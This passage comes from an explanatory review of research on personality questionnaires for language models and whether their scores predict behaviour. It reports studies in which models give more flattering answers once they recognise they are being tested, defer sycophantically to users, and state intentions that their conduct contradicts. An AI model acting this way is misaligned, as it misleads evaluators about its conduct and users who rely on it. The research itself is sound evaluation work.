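|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 | 1.1 |
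| Conscientiousness | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 | 1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 | 0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 | −1.1 |

A model that reproduced typical human self-descriptions would score close to the human averages, but GPT-5 does so only on extraversion. A general tendency to choose flattering answers doesn't fit perfectly either, because people usually consider extraversion desirable too. The taught self-description hypothesis fits best, because the scores match roughly how one would describe a good assistant: curious, diligent, kind and calm, but not especially outgoing.

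Assistants' answers also vary less than people's. In Carpi and De Vincenzo's comparison, the Italian students' answers to a single item typically had a standard deviation above 1.2. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied far less, even when each prompt described a different student. Its simulated students were more agreeable, extraverted and open than the real ones, but less conscientious. Flattering answers would have raised conscientiousness too, so a stereotype of students may have lowered it.

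These comparisons are evidence that an assistant's score does not come mainly from how people describe themselves. They are weaker evidence about base models, which may more closely resemble the people who wrote their training text.

### Word meaning

The Big Five came from studies of trait words, so a critic who calls a model's profile "only language" has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to people. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tested the lexical hypothesis behind those studies. They used language models instead of people's ratings to measure the similarities between trait adjectives, then ran the usual factor analysis.

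The first three factors resembled those from people's ratings of 435 adjectives, with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 would mean proportional loadings. The result held for other sets of adjectives and other models, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. Cutler and Condon's data reflect word meaning rather than judgements of behaviour. They don't consider this a problem, because under the lexical hypothesis the two have the same structure.

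*Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) reports a less favourable result from grouping 2,818 trait adjectives, first by numerical representations of their meaning and then by how people used them in a million Reddit comments. These methods did not produce cohesive traits. A model whose answers cleanly separate all five traits may therefore have learned the Big Five partly from text about them.

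Arnulf and colleagues asked how well word meaning can predict people's answers to a questionnaire. They used two algorithms to measure how similar each pair of items was in meaning. One learned which words occur in similar contexts from newspapers, business magazines and press releases. This kind of algorithm gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although they share no words. The other algorithm used a database of word meanings compiled by linguists.

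The researchers then checked whether these similarities predicted how people's answers to the items correlated. In a leadership survey of 1,649 employees, the similarities explained 79% of the variation among 990 correlations. In two other sets of workplace questionnaires, they explained 53% and 47%. Someone could therefore have predicted many of the surveys' findings from the similarities alone.

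The 79% somewhat overstates how much wording can explain. The algorithms could barely distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs of items should correlate negatively. In *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) later found that text from the business press best explained answers about leadership, while text from ordinary newspapers best explained answers about motivation.

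When Arnulf and colleagues tried the same method on the answers of 5,332 business students to a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, it explained only 0.4% of the variation among the correlations. The five factors were clearly present in the students' answers, but the algorithms could not predict them from the wording. Arnulf and colleagues expected this because people who write personality tests often avoid near-synonyms.

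Researchers can use this exception to compare language models with people. If wording predicts a model's personality answers much better than it predicts people's, the model is probably relying on word meaning where people draw on something else. The comparison needs newer algorithms, because those of 2014 were crude and might miss links that a current model picks up easily.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the role of wording by rewriting the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 40 items of a values questionnaire to make it less obvious what each item measured. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For each of eight open models, they calculated how much of the variation in item scores depended on which trait the item belonged to.

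This share averaged 49% on the original Big Five items and 24% on the rewritten ones. Grouping the items at random would give 9%, so the rewriting removed about 63% of the structure above chance. The share fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell less, from 53% to 43%, and in only five of the eight models.

This is good evidence that obvious trait words make models' answers look more orderly, but two other things may have contributed to the drop. The rewritten items may be poorer measures, because a talkative person isn't necessarily the last one talking. Human answers to the new items would show how much this matters. The rewriting may also have hidden which answers are flattering. A model that rates itself highly on every trait except neuroticism will produce a large share, and it can do this only if it can identify which items are about neuroticism.

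### Test recall

When a test's items appear in a model's training text, researchers call the test contaminated. Contamination raises the score on a mathematics exam, because the model may have memorised the right answers. A personality item has no right answer, so a model could have memorised the whole questionnaire and still answer it like any other set of statements. Supporting the recall hypothesis therefore requires showing both that the model has memorised the questionnaire and that this changes its answers.

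Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on their knowledge of four questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number (similarity to the real wording) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a short definition of what the item measures |
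| Fill in the key word missing from an item (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41 for the models near the bottom, depending on the questionnaire |
| Match items to traits (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the Big Five Inventory |
| State how many points each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that earns a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

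Han and colleagues conclude that the most popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated. The evidence is convincing for GPT-5, because it restored nearly four in five of the missing words. But when the average model tried to write out an item, the result was no closer to the real wording than a definition of the trait would be.

The last three tasks are weak evidence of memory, because a model can do them by understanding the items. Someone who had never seen the Big Five Inventory could guess that "has a forgiving nature" belongs to agreeableness. Models evidently don't need to remember a questionnaire to answer it strategically. Qwen3-235B filled in only 18% of the missing words, the fewest of any model, yet its average error in hitting a target score was 0.12, almost as low as GPT-5's.

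Han and colleagues leave open how contamination affects scores. New items can help answer this. In Carpi and De Vincenzo's study, GPT-4 Turbo answered a questionnaire that a GPT model had recently written, and its profile was still mostly flattering, so a flattering profile doesn't depend on remembering published items. This doesn't rule out a looser kind of recall, in which the model identifies the task as a personality test and has learned which results people admire.

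### Answers that become more flattering in a recognisable test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models, all now old, and varied how many items each prompt contained. They started a new conversation for every batch, so the model never saw items from earlier batches. If a model answers each item on its content alone, batch size should make no difference.

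It made a large difference to GPT-4:

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction that people usually consider desirable. When the batch grew from one item to ten, the other models' scores moved the same way, by 0.18 (Llama 2) to 0.98 (Llama 3) human standard deviations.

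Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that they were being evaluated. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and gave it only one item, its answers changed about as much as when the prompt contained five items, even though it had no other items to compare.

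Results were similar with paraphrased items, random orders and different temperatures, so the effect does not depend on exact wording or sampling noise. A habit of agreeing cannot fully explain the effect, because about half of it remained when Salecha and colleagues reversed every item so that disagreeing was the flattering response.

A less suspicious explanation is also possible. Most of GPT-4's scores from single items were close to 3, the middle of the scale. A model given one odd statement without context may choose the neutral answer, then give more definite answers once it is clear what sort of questions these are. If the model usually describes itself in flattering terms, those definite answers would produce the same table. A drop in the number of "3" answers would support this explanation.

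Under either explanation, the score depends on how the researcher presents the test. The invented model's answers to the ten items might average 4.0 when the items share one prompt and 3.3 when each is asked separately. Someone who compares two models therefore has to use the same number of items per prompt for both.

The experiment doesn't show which part of training taught the models to do this. They could have learned it from human text, since people also flatter themselves in surveys, or developers could have rewarded it in post-training. Salecha and colleagues leave that question to future research. Running the same test on base models would help answer it.

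### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model with its own base version shows what post-training changed. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than base models on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their scores also varied less, except on agreeableness. Zierahn and colleagues found a similar shift towards desirable traits.

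The taught self-description hypothesis predicts such a shift, but post-training could also produce it just by teaching the models to read the items. Base models often fail to follow a questionnaire, and answers that ignore the items average about 3 on a balanced scale. Once the models learned to read the items, a flattering self-description that was already there would become visible. Results from the older models that Pellert and colleagues tested suggest that some of it was already there.

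Song and colleagues provide a better comparison, using four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and both versions of their items. On the original values questionnaire, the value an item measured accounted for 42% of the variation before tuning and 61% after. On the rewritten items, it accounted for 45% both before and after. If tuning had only made the models better at filling in questionnaires, the share should have risen for both versions. Tuning seems to have taught the models to respond to particular values when an item mentions them openly.

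The evidence is limited, since four pairs would all differ in the predicted direction one time in 16 by chance. Song and colleagues also did not consistently find a similar difference on the Big Five Inventory, so the result may not apply to agreeableness.

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on different descriptions of itself and give each copy the questionnaire.

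### Whether an origin in training makes a score meaningless

Even if one of the four hypotheses fully explained the 4.0, that would not by itself make the score meaningless. Some critics would say it does, because the agreeableness came from the training text and not from the model. But the same argument would rule out human personality, since people get their traits from their genes, upbringing and surroundings, and learn from others the words they use to describe themselves. A woman whose parents taught her to be patient is still patient. Pellert and colleagues draw the same parallel, comparing developers' interventions in training with education and discipline.

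They also warn against taking the parallel too far, because a model's traits come purely from language and are much narrower than a person's. This is a reason to doubt that a model has the human trait, but not to doubt that it has some disposition. A chatbot does most of its work in language, so training on text about how kind people talk could well make it talk kindly.

How a model learned an answer matters when it shows that the model would have given the same answer however it behaved. Many schoolchildren learn to recite that they honour their parents, but the recitation isn't evidence of how they behave, because rude children know it as well as polite ones. Post-training could make a score equally uninformative by teaching every assistant to call itself kind, whether or not it is. But if the same examples taught a model both to treat users kindly and to call itself kind, the score would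 be a good sign of how it behaves.

People's upbringing can also teach them to say one thing and do another, but they can correct their self-description by remembering how they have acted. A model in a fresh conversation can't do this, so its training can more easily make its self-description differ from its conduct. The origin of the answers is therefore a better reason to doubt them in a model than in a person.

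A score is meaningless as a measure of disposition if text about personality, or about the assistant's personality, is enough to explain the answers and the answers are unconnected to anything else the model does. The first condition alone is not sufficient, because the same text may also have shaped the model's conduct. Song and colleagues provide some evidence that the connection is missing. In their four pairs, tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially desirable values in 11 of 12 comparisons. Scores based on the probability the models assigned to replies expressing those values, in response to realistic questions from users, rose in only seven of the 12.

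### How to check a given score

Anyone who can question the model again can find out which hypothesis best fits its score. In the invented example, the researcher would change one thing at a time and keep the model version, settings and number of items per prompt the same.

| What to change | Result that would count for a hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Reword each item but keep its meaning and the obvious trait words | A clear change in the score supports test recall |
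| Describe concrete conduct without a trait word, such as "calls people names after losing an argument" for "Insult people" | If answers to different items stop fitting together, this supports word meaning |
| Ask the base version the same items, if the developer has released it | Scores with the same average and spread as people's support human self-description |
| Ask both versions to rate an average person as well as themselves | If post-training raised the self-rating but not the rating of the average person, this supports taught self-description |

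The researcher should also repeat the original items one at a time, first without and then with a statement that they come from a personality test. If the score rises from 3.3 to 4.0 when the statement is added, it depends on the model recognising the test. The model could have learned to give flattering answers on tests from people, from research on questionnaires or from its developer, so the rise doesn't show which hypothesis is correct.

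Ten items are too few to detect small effects. If the difference between the answers to an item and its rewritten version has a standard deviation of 0.8 across items, the average difference has a standard error of 0.8/√10 ≈ 0.25. Only an average change of about 0.5 or more would be distinguishable from noise. With 40 items, this threshold falls to about 0.25.

Suppose the researcher uses 40 items, 20 keyed in each direction, and the model again scores 4.0. It scores 3.9 on the reworded items and 3.8 on the descriptions of conduct, and its answers are still consistent with each other. It rates an average person at 3.4. These results are evidence against test recall and limit word meaning to a small role at most. The gap of 0.6 between the model's ratings of itself and of an average person suggests that it is not just repeating its description of people in general.

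The base version's score of 3.1 is mostly evidence that it can't fill in the questionnaire, so it isn't the strong support for taught self-description that it appears to be. Its mean answer is 3.6 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, which means it answers nearly the same way regardless of the items' content. The researcher could try a format that suits the base version better, such as the start of an interview in which a speaker describes themselves.

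If the base version still did not describe itself as especially agreeable, taught self-description would be the best explanation of the 4.0. The score would then describe the assistant character as its developer wants it to appear, a version of the third reading. If test recall or word meaning alone explained the score, it would support only the fourth reading, that this is how the model answers questionnaires. If human self-description explained it, the researcher would learn more about the people who wrote the training text than about the model.

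None of these comparisons shows whether the assistant is as accommodating as it claims. The researcher also needs a sample of its conversations, and preferably conversations from several models or versions whose scores differ. If those with higher scores are no more patient with rude users and no less likely to insult them, the text about personality has shaped how the models describe themselves but not the behavior the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

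## Test whether the score predicts behaviour

In psychology, criterion validity is how well a test score predicts something outside the test, called the criterion. For an entrance exam, the criterion might be students' marks a year later. For the invented model's agreeableness score of 4.0, it could be how often the model gives way to users who are wrong, or how politely it answers rude ones.

### How well personality predicts what people do

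People's personality scores predict single acts poorly, so it would be unfair to expect much more of a language model's scores. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% (0.20²) of the variation in the behaviour.

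An agreeable person may refuse a favour because they are late for a train. Such accidents average out over many occasions, so a trait predicts someone's usual conduct better than it predicts any one act. If a trait correlates at r with each act, and the acts correlate with one another at c on average, then the trait's correlation with the average of n acts is

rₙ = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

With r = 0.20 and c = 0.10, the correlation rises to 0.46 for ten acts and 0.53 for 20.

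Another way to predict behaviour better is to ask about the particular act. According to Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour, what people do depends largely on their intentions, which depend in turn on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on this theory therefore specify the act and its context, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of broad ones such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In a review cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, people's stated intentions correlated with the matching behaviour at about 0.47.

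A fair test of whether a broad trait predicts behaviour needs either many acts or many respondents. A study needs about 194 independent respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. Most studies of language models test between 8 and 20 models, so the lack of a significant correlation in one of them is only weak evidence that a broad trait doesn't predict behaviour.

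### What has to differ before anything can correlate

Researchers who ask whether a score "predicts behaviour" may be comparing different things, and the answer for one comparison does not apply to another.

| What differs between the data points | What a positive correlation would mean |
|---|---|
| The models | Models that rate themselves as more agreeable are more accommodating |
| The settings of one model, such as its temperature | Under settings where the model rates itself as more agreeable, it is also more accommodating |
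| The traits of one model | The traits on which the model rates itself highest are the ones its replies express most |

Someone choosing between chatbots needs a test that compares models. Comparing settings instead can miss a stable trait, as can a factor analysis of one model's repeated runs.

This problem affects the best-known negative result. In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues tested 12 assistants, all now old, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

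- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. The number measured risk-taking.
- In a word-association task, it matched names from two social groups with good and bad words, which measured stereotyping.
- It answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy, and its first rating with its second.
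- It judged moral dilemmas, saw a user's opposing opinion and judged them again. Switching to the user's view counted as sycophancy.

The researchers ran everything 27 times per model, with three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), three temperatures and three runs of each combination. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, more than the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance.

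The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters did best, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, and was the only model reliably above 50%. If all 12 models were at chance, the probability that at least one would appear reliably above 50% is about 26%.

For each model, the analysis tested whether runs with a higher trait score also showed more of the related behaviour. The researchers gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, matched only by their settings. The result is good evidence that small fluctuations in a model's score don't predict its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that agreeable models behave no differently from disagreeable ones.

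### Personas that change the answers more than the conduct

Pengrui Han and colleagues also created a large difference in self-description by telling the models to play an agreeable character. They then tested how well the questionnaire answers and the models' behaviour predicted whether a model was playing that character. When the agreeableness score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model was playing the character were at least 37 times as high. For an equal increase in sycophancy, they were between 0.95 and 1.38 times as high, depending on how the prompt described the character. Telling the models to play a character with strong self-control also changed their self-ratings but had no reliable effect on how they played the card game.

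This experiment is more convincing because there was a real difference that the model's behaviour could have reflected. Its weakness is that it used the rate of switching as the criterion. A warm and considerate character might listen to a user's opinion on a moral dilemma without adopting it, so the persona may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways even though the rate of switching did not change.

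Assigned traits did affect behaviour in a study of disputes. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 disputes between people with disputes between two copies of a model, each assigned a Big Five profile. The copies played the buyer and seller of a sports jersey, arguing over a refund, bad reviews and an apology. In all three models tested, copies assigned higher agreeableness gained less from the settlement. Among people, no trait predicted gains. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but assigned neuroticism had no such effect in any of the models.

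Agreeable copies may have lost out partly because Kwon and colleagues also made them attach more importance to the apology. Even so, the results suggest that a persona can change what a model does without reproducing the links between personality and behaviour found in people. That would be a problem for someone using models in place of human participants, but not necessarily for someone who only wants a more accommodating chatbot.

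### Models that reject prejudice in a questionnaire

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models scales for sexism, racism and morality, then tasks that an ordinary user might set, and compared the models with one another. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in their stated race, and the researchers checked whether the models sent white users to better-off areas. For moral values, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported. The comparison with behaviour covered 16 models because one did not follow the task instructions well enough.

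The scales correlated with one another much as they do in people, so a researcher who checked only the questionnaires might have called them valid. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. With only 17 models, though, even that correlation falls just short of statistical significance.

The scales did not predict the models' behaviour. Each scale's correlation with its task was either negative or weakly positive. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

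Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, post-training has changed the model's answers about prejudice without changing how it writes about women.

Model size could also explain the negative correlations. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but give more biased housing recommendations. Perhaps larger models have learned both to reject racist statements and to tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones. If so, the scores and the recommendations would be related only through size, and the negative correlations should disappear among models of similar size.

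Jung and colleagues used only one task for each construct, so a poor choice of task could make a good scale look bad. For example, stereotyped words in a reference letter may reflect the letters in the training text more than any view of women. But whatever the scale measures, a company can't use it to decide whether a model is safe to write reference letters.

*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts the kindness and precision that models claim with their known sycophancy and factual errors. To test whether these claims predict behaviour, one would need to check whether the models that claim the most precision make the fewest errors.

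### Questionnaire answers and likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the traits of one model at a time in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, another version of their paper on questionnaire wording. They used 104 real queries, some from conversations with chatbots and some from people seeking advice, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short personality and values questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing a trait if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, with people's scores on that trait.

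For eight open models, Song and colleagues calculated the probability of each reply and averaged the logarithms over the replies for each trait:

score(c) = (1/|R_c|) × Σ log P(r | query)

The sum runs over R_c, the set of replies r that express trait c. They then ranked the traits once by this score and once by the model's questionnaire answers. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Ten values | Big Five traits |
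|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Longer questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires therefore agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the replies. The figures for individual models are less reliable because each is based on only five traits. On the Big Five Inventory they ranged from −0.50 for two of the models to 0.90 for the large Qwen 3 model, but random rankings would reach at least 0.90 or at most −0.90 about 8% of the time.

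Song and colleagues think the questionnaires agree because models can identify the trait each item measures. They asked seven models whether each item measured a given trait, and scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed items and false alarms. The average was 0.84 for the Big Five Inventory and 0.10 for the queries with replies. For instance, one query asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and it is hard to see that this measures agreeableness. A model that favours flattering answers can do so consistently only where it recognises the trait, so this bias would affect the questionnaires but not the replies.

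This plausibly explains why the questionnaire answers are so orderly, but it does not settle whether the models lack dispositions, because the replies may measure traits badly. A correlation of 0.3 means that a trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in how people rated a reply. The rest depends on things like the reply's advice and tone. Length also affects the score, because each extra word usually makes a text less probable and the formula does not correct for this. Traits with longer replies would then rank low in every model. The threshold of 0.3 "in size" could also admit replies that agreeable people found unlike their own thinking, and the formula would count these towards agreeableness.

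In the replies, the trait accounted for about 2% of the variation in probability, no more than random groupings would produce. If the reply scores are that noisy, even an excellent questionnaire's scores could not agree with them. To test this, researchers could split the replies for each trait into two halves and rank the traits separately in each. If the two rankings disagreed, the low correlations with the questionnaires would reflect noise in the reply scores more than flaws in the questionnaires.

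Song and colleagues also gave seven models demographic personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person, and measured how the models' values shifted. On the 40-item values questionnaire, 62 of 80 shifts went in the same direction as the real difference between groups in a European survey, but the standardised shifts were about three times as large as the human ones. In the replies, 40 of 80 shifts went in the right direction, as expected by chance. The questionnaire alone would have made these personas look far more successful than they were. The personas of Serapio-García and colleagues did carry over into social media posts, but their prompts described the intended trait directly, whereas a word like "elderly" doesn't specify which values the model should express.

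### Asking about the specific act

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the earlier test was too hard because it used broad traits and had the models do the tasks in a new conversation, without their questionnaire answers. Their new study changed both conditions. It tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same kinds of task: risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

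For each task, the researchers wrote questions about two opposing policies. For sycophancy, one policy was to judge independently and the other was to defer when uncertain. The models rated their attitude to each policy, the outside pressure they felt to follow it, their control over following it and their intention to do so. Each model answered under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving about 54 observations per model and task across the two policies. The model then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a separate one with the same settings. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with its answers.

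| Task | Questions used | Correlation in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks. This is close to the 0.47 found for intentions in humans, but the comparison is rough because the highest correlation, for honesty, comes from questions about attitude rather than intentions.

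Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behaviour, even in the same conversation. On those three tasks, the most predictive trait for each task correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Across all models, tasks and traits, three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

Separating the conversations removed most of the agreement. Of the 11 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across tasks. Claude's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The large Qwen 3 model's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

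### Shared causes and priming

A model's answers and conduct can agree because something else affects both. For example, a habit from training or an instruction in the system prompt may lead the model to say that it judges independently and also to do so. Kocielnik and colleagues call this common-cause coupling. In that case, deleting the answers would not change the conduct.

The other possibility is that the questionnaire primes the model when both are part of the same conversation as the task. A model that has just written that it intends to judge independently may then do so to stay consistent with what it wrote. If so, the agreement between score and behaviour disappears when the questionnaire is removed from the conversation.

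A simple equation shows how separate conversations distinguish the two. Let S be the self-report, Z the shared cause and B the behaviour, each with a variance of 1. In one conversation,

B = bZ + cS + noise

where b is the effect of the shared cause and c is the effect of having the questionnaire in view. If S correlates with Z at a, the correlation between self-report and behaviour is ab + c. In a separate conversation the model cannot see S, so c drops out and only ab remains. The difference between the two correlations is a rough estimate of priming. It is 0.67 − 0.53 = 0.14 for honesty and 0.47 − (−0.07) = 0.54 for sycophancy. On this estimate, priming accounts for all the agreement on sycophancy but only about a fifth of it on honesty.

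The models' behaviour supports this explanation. Several models almost never gave way to the other opinion after filling in the questionnaire, but gave way in 75% to 100% of cases in a separate conversation. Their answers about sycophancy stayed fairly similar across the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.59. A safety team that ran the questionnaire and the test together could conclude that such a model resists social pressure. But real users do not ask a chatbot about its intentions before they disagree with it, so the model would usually give way to them.

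Priming could come from the model's own answers or just from the questions, which mention the policy repeatedly. To find out which, a researcher could replace every answer in the conversation with its opposite before the task. If the model's behaviour changed to match the edited answers, the answers were responsible. If it stayed the same, the questions alone were probably enough.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether a persona would help a model stay consistent between conversations. They replaced the 27 settings with 30 character descriptions. The models' self-reports generally became more stable, but their correlation with behaviour did not recover. Across separate conversations, the correlation rose from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lacked a positive correlation gained one.

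### What a correlation within one model can show

Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between answers and conduct for honesty. They calculated it within each model, across settings and policies, and then averaged over models. It therefore doesn't show whether models that claim to be more honest are more honest, because it would be the same if every model were equally honest.

Because there are two policies, the 54 observations also provide less evidence than they seem to. Kocielnik and colleagues score conduct by how well it fits the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 5 and its intention to defer at 2, under all 27 settings. In separate conversations, it judges independently 80% of the time whatever the settings. Its conduct then scores 0.8 in the 27 rows about independence and 0.2 in the 27 rows about deferring. The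 correlation across all 54 rows is 1, but together they provide only one useful finding about the model, that it prefers independence and usually acts that way.

The policies may also explain part of the advantage over the Big Five. A question about deferring to others can change both the model's answers and its later conduct, and the resulting differences can correlate. Big Five items name no policy, so they create no such differences. We therefore cannot attribute the whole gap between 0.40 and 0.07 to specific wording. A fairer comparison would look at the 27 settings under one policy at a time.

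Kocielnik and colleagues state in their appendix that differences in self-report between models do correlate with differences in behaviour, which is the paper's most relevant claim for someone choosing between models. With 11 models, however, a correlation has to be at least 0.60 to be statistically significant, so the finding needs repeating with a larger set.

### The inverted result for implicit bias

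The correlation for implicit bias is −0.59, so the stronger a model's stated intention to avoid stereotypes, the more it seems to use them. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it worse. Because the correlation persists in separate conversations, they also take it as a sign that training shaped both the intention and the bias.

The scoring method suggests a simpler explanation. The two policies were to sort words without bias and to sort them quickly and intuitively. Suppose a model rates its intention to follow the first at 5 and the second at 3, but sorts by stereotype to the same extent in both cases. Its conduct might then score 0.2 for fit with the unbiased policy and 0.8 for fit with the intuitive one. The correlation between intention and conduct would be −1, although the model's bias never changed and no effort backfired.

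The other results fit this explanation. Most models had strong stereotyped associations regardless of the questionnaire's content, and their scores for conduct correlated at 0.98 between the two kinds of conversation. A researcher with the data could test this with only the 27 rows about unbiased sorting. If stronger intentions go with more stereotyping within those rows, the comparison with human suppression becomes more plausible. If they do not, the negative correlation only means that the models' answers favour one policy while their behaviour is closer to the other.

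The task is also weak support for the theory of planned behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues included it partly as a control, because people cannot fully control implicit associations, so intentions should not predict them in the usual way and the correlation should be near zero. But they also expected that safety training might invert the link, so a negative correlation fits their predictions too. They count significant negative results on this task among the 41 of 77 correlations that agree with the theory, which makes the theory look more successful than the other three tasks alone would.

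Even if the simpler explanation is right, the result matters to anyone auditing a model for bias. The models' stated intentions to avoid stereotypes did not predict their behaviour, much as low sexism scores did not predict the reference letters in the study by Jung and colleagues.

### What it would take to test the 4.0

To test whether agreeableness scores like the 4.0 predict behaviour, a researcher would have to choose which behaviour to predict before seeing any results, and measure it in fresh conversations that don't include the questionnaire. Suppose they measure how often a model gives way to a user who insists on a wrong answer, using 40 conversations with each of many models. If the models give way 30% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each measured rate has a standard error of about √(0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.0725. The reliability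 of the measured rates is then about 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.0725²) ≈ 0.66.

Errors in both measures shrink the correlation between them. If the researcher averages the questionnaire over enough prompts to give it a reliability of 0.85, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as

0.50 × √(0.66 × 0.85) ≈ 0.37

An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37 requires about 55 models. With 400 conversations per model, the observed correlation would be 0.45, and about 36 models would be enough. The number of models actually needed is higher, because many are too closely related to count as independent respondents.

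For someone with a single model, watching how it behaves takes much less work. If the model gave way in 12 of 40 conversations, they could estimate that it gives way in about 30% of such cases, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The questionnaire would save work only if other researchers had already shown, on many similar models, that it predicts this behaviour.

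## Use constructs made for language models and test them by intervention

A questionnaire could fail to predict a model's behaviour for two reasons. Human traits like agreeableness may be the wrong ones to measure, because language models differ in other ways, such as how readily they refuse requests or how many warnings they add. Or models may describe themselves inaccurately whatever the trait. A researcher can test which reason applies by keeping the questionnaire format but replacing the human traits with habits that people have observed in models. If the new scores predict behaviour, the human traits were the problem. If they don't, the problem is probably self-report.

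Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, ran this test in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).

### Three hundred questions about what models do

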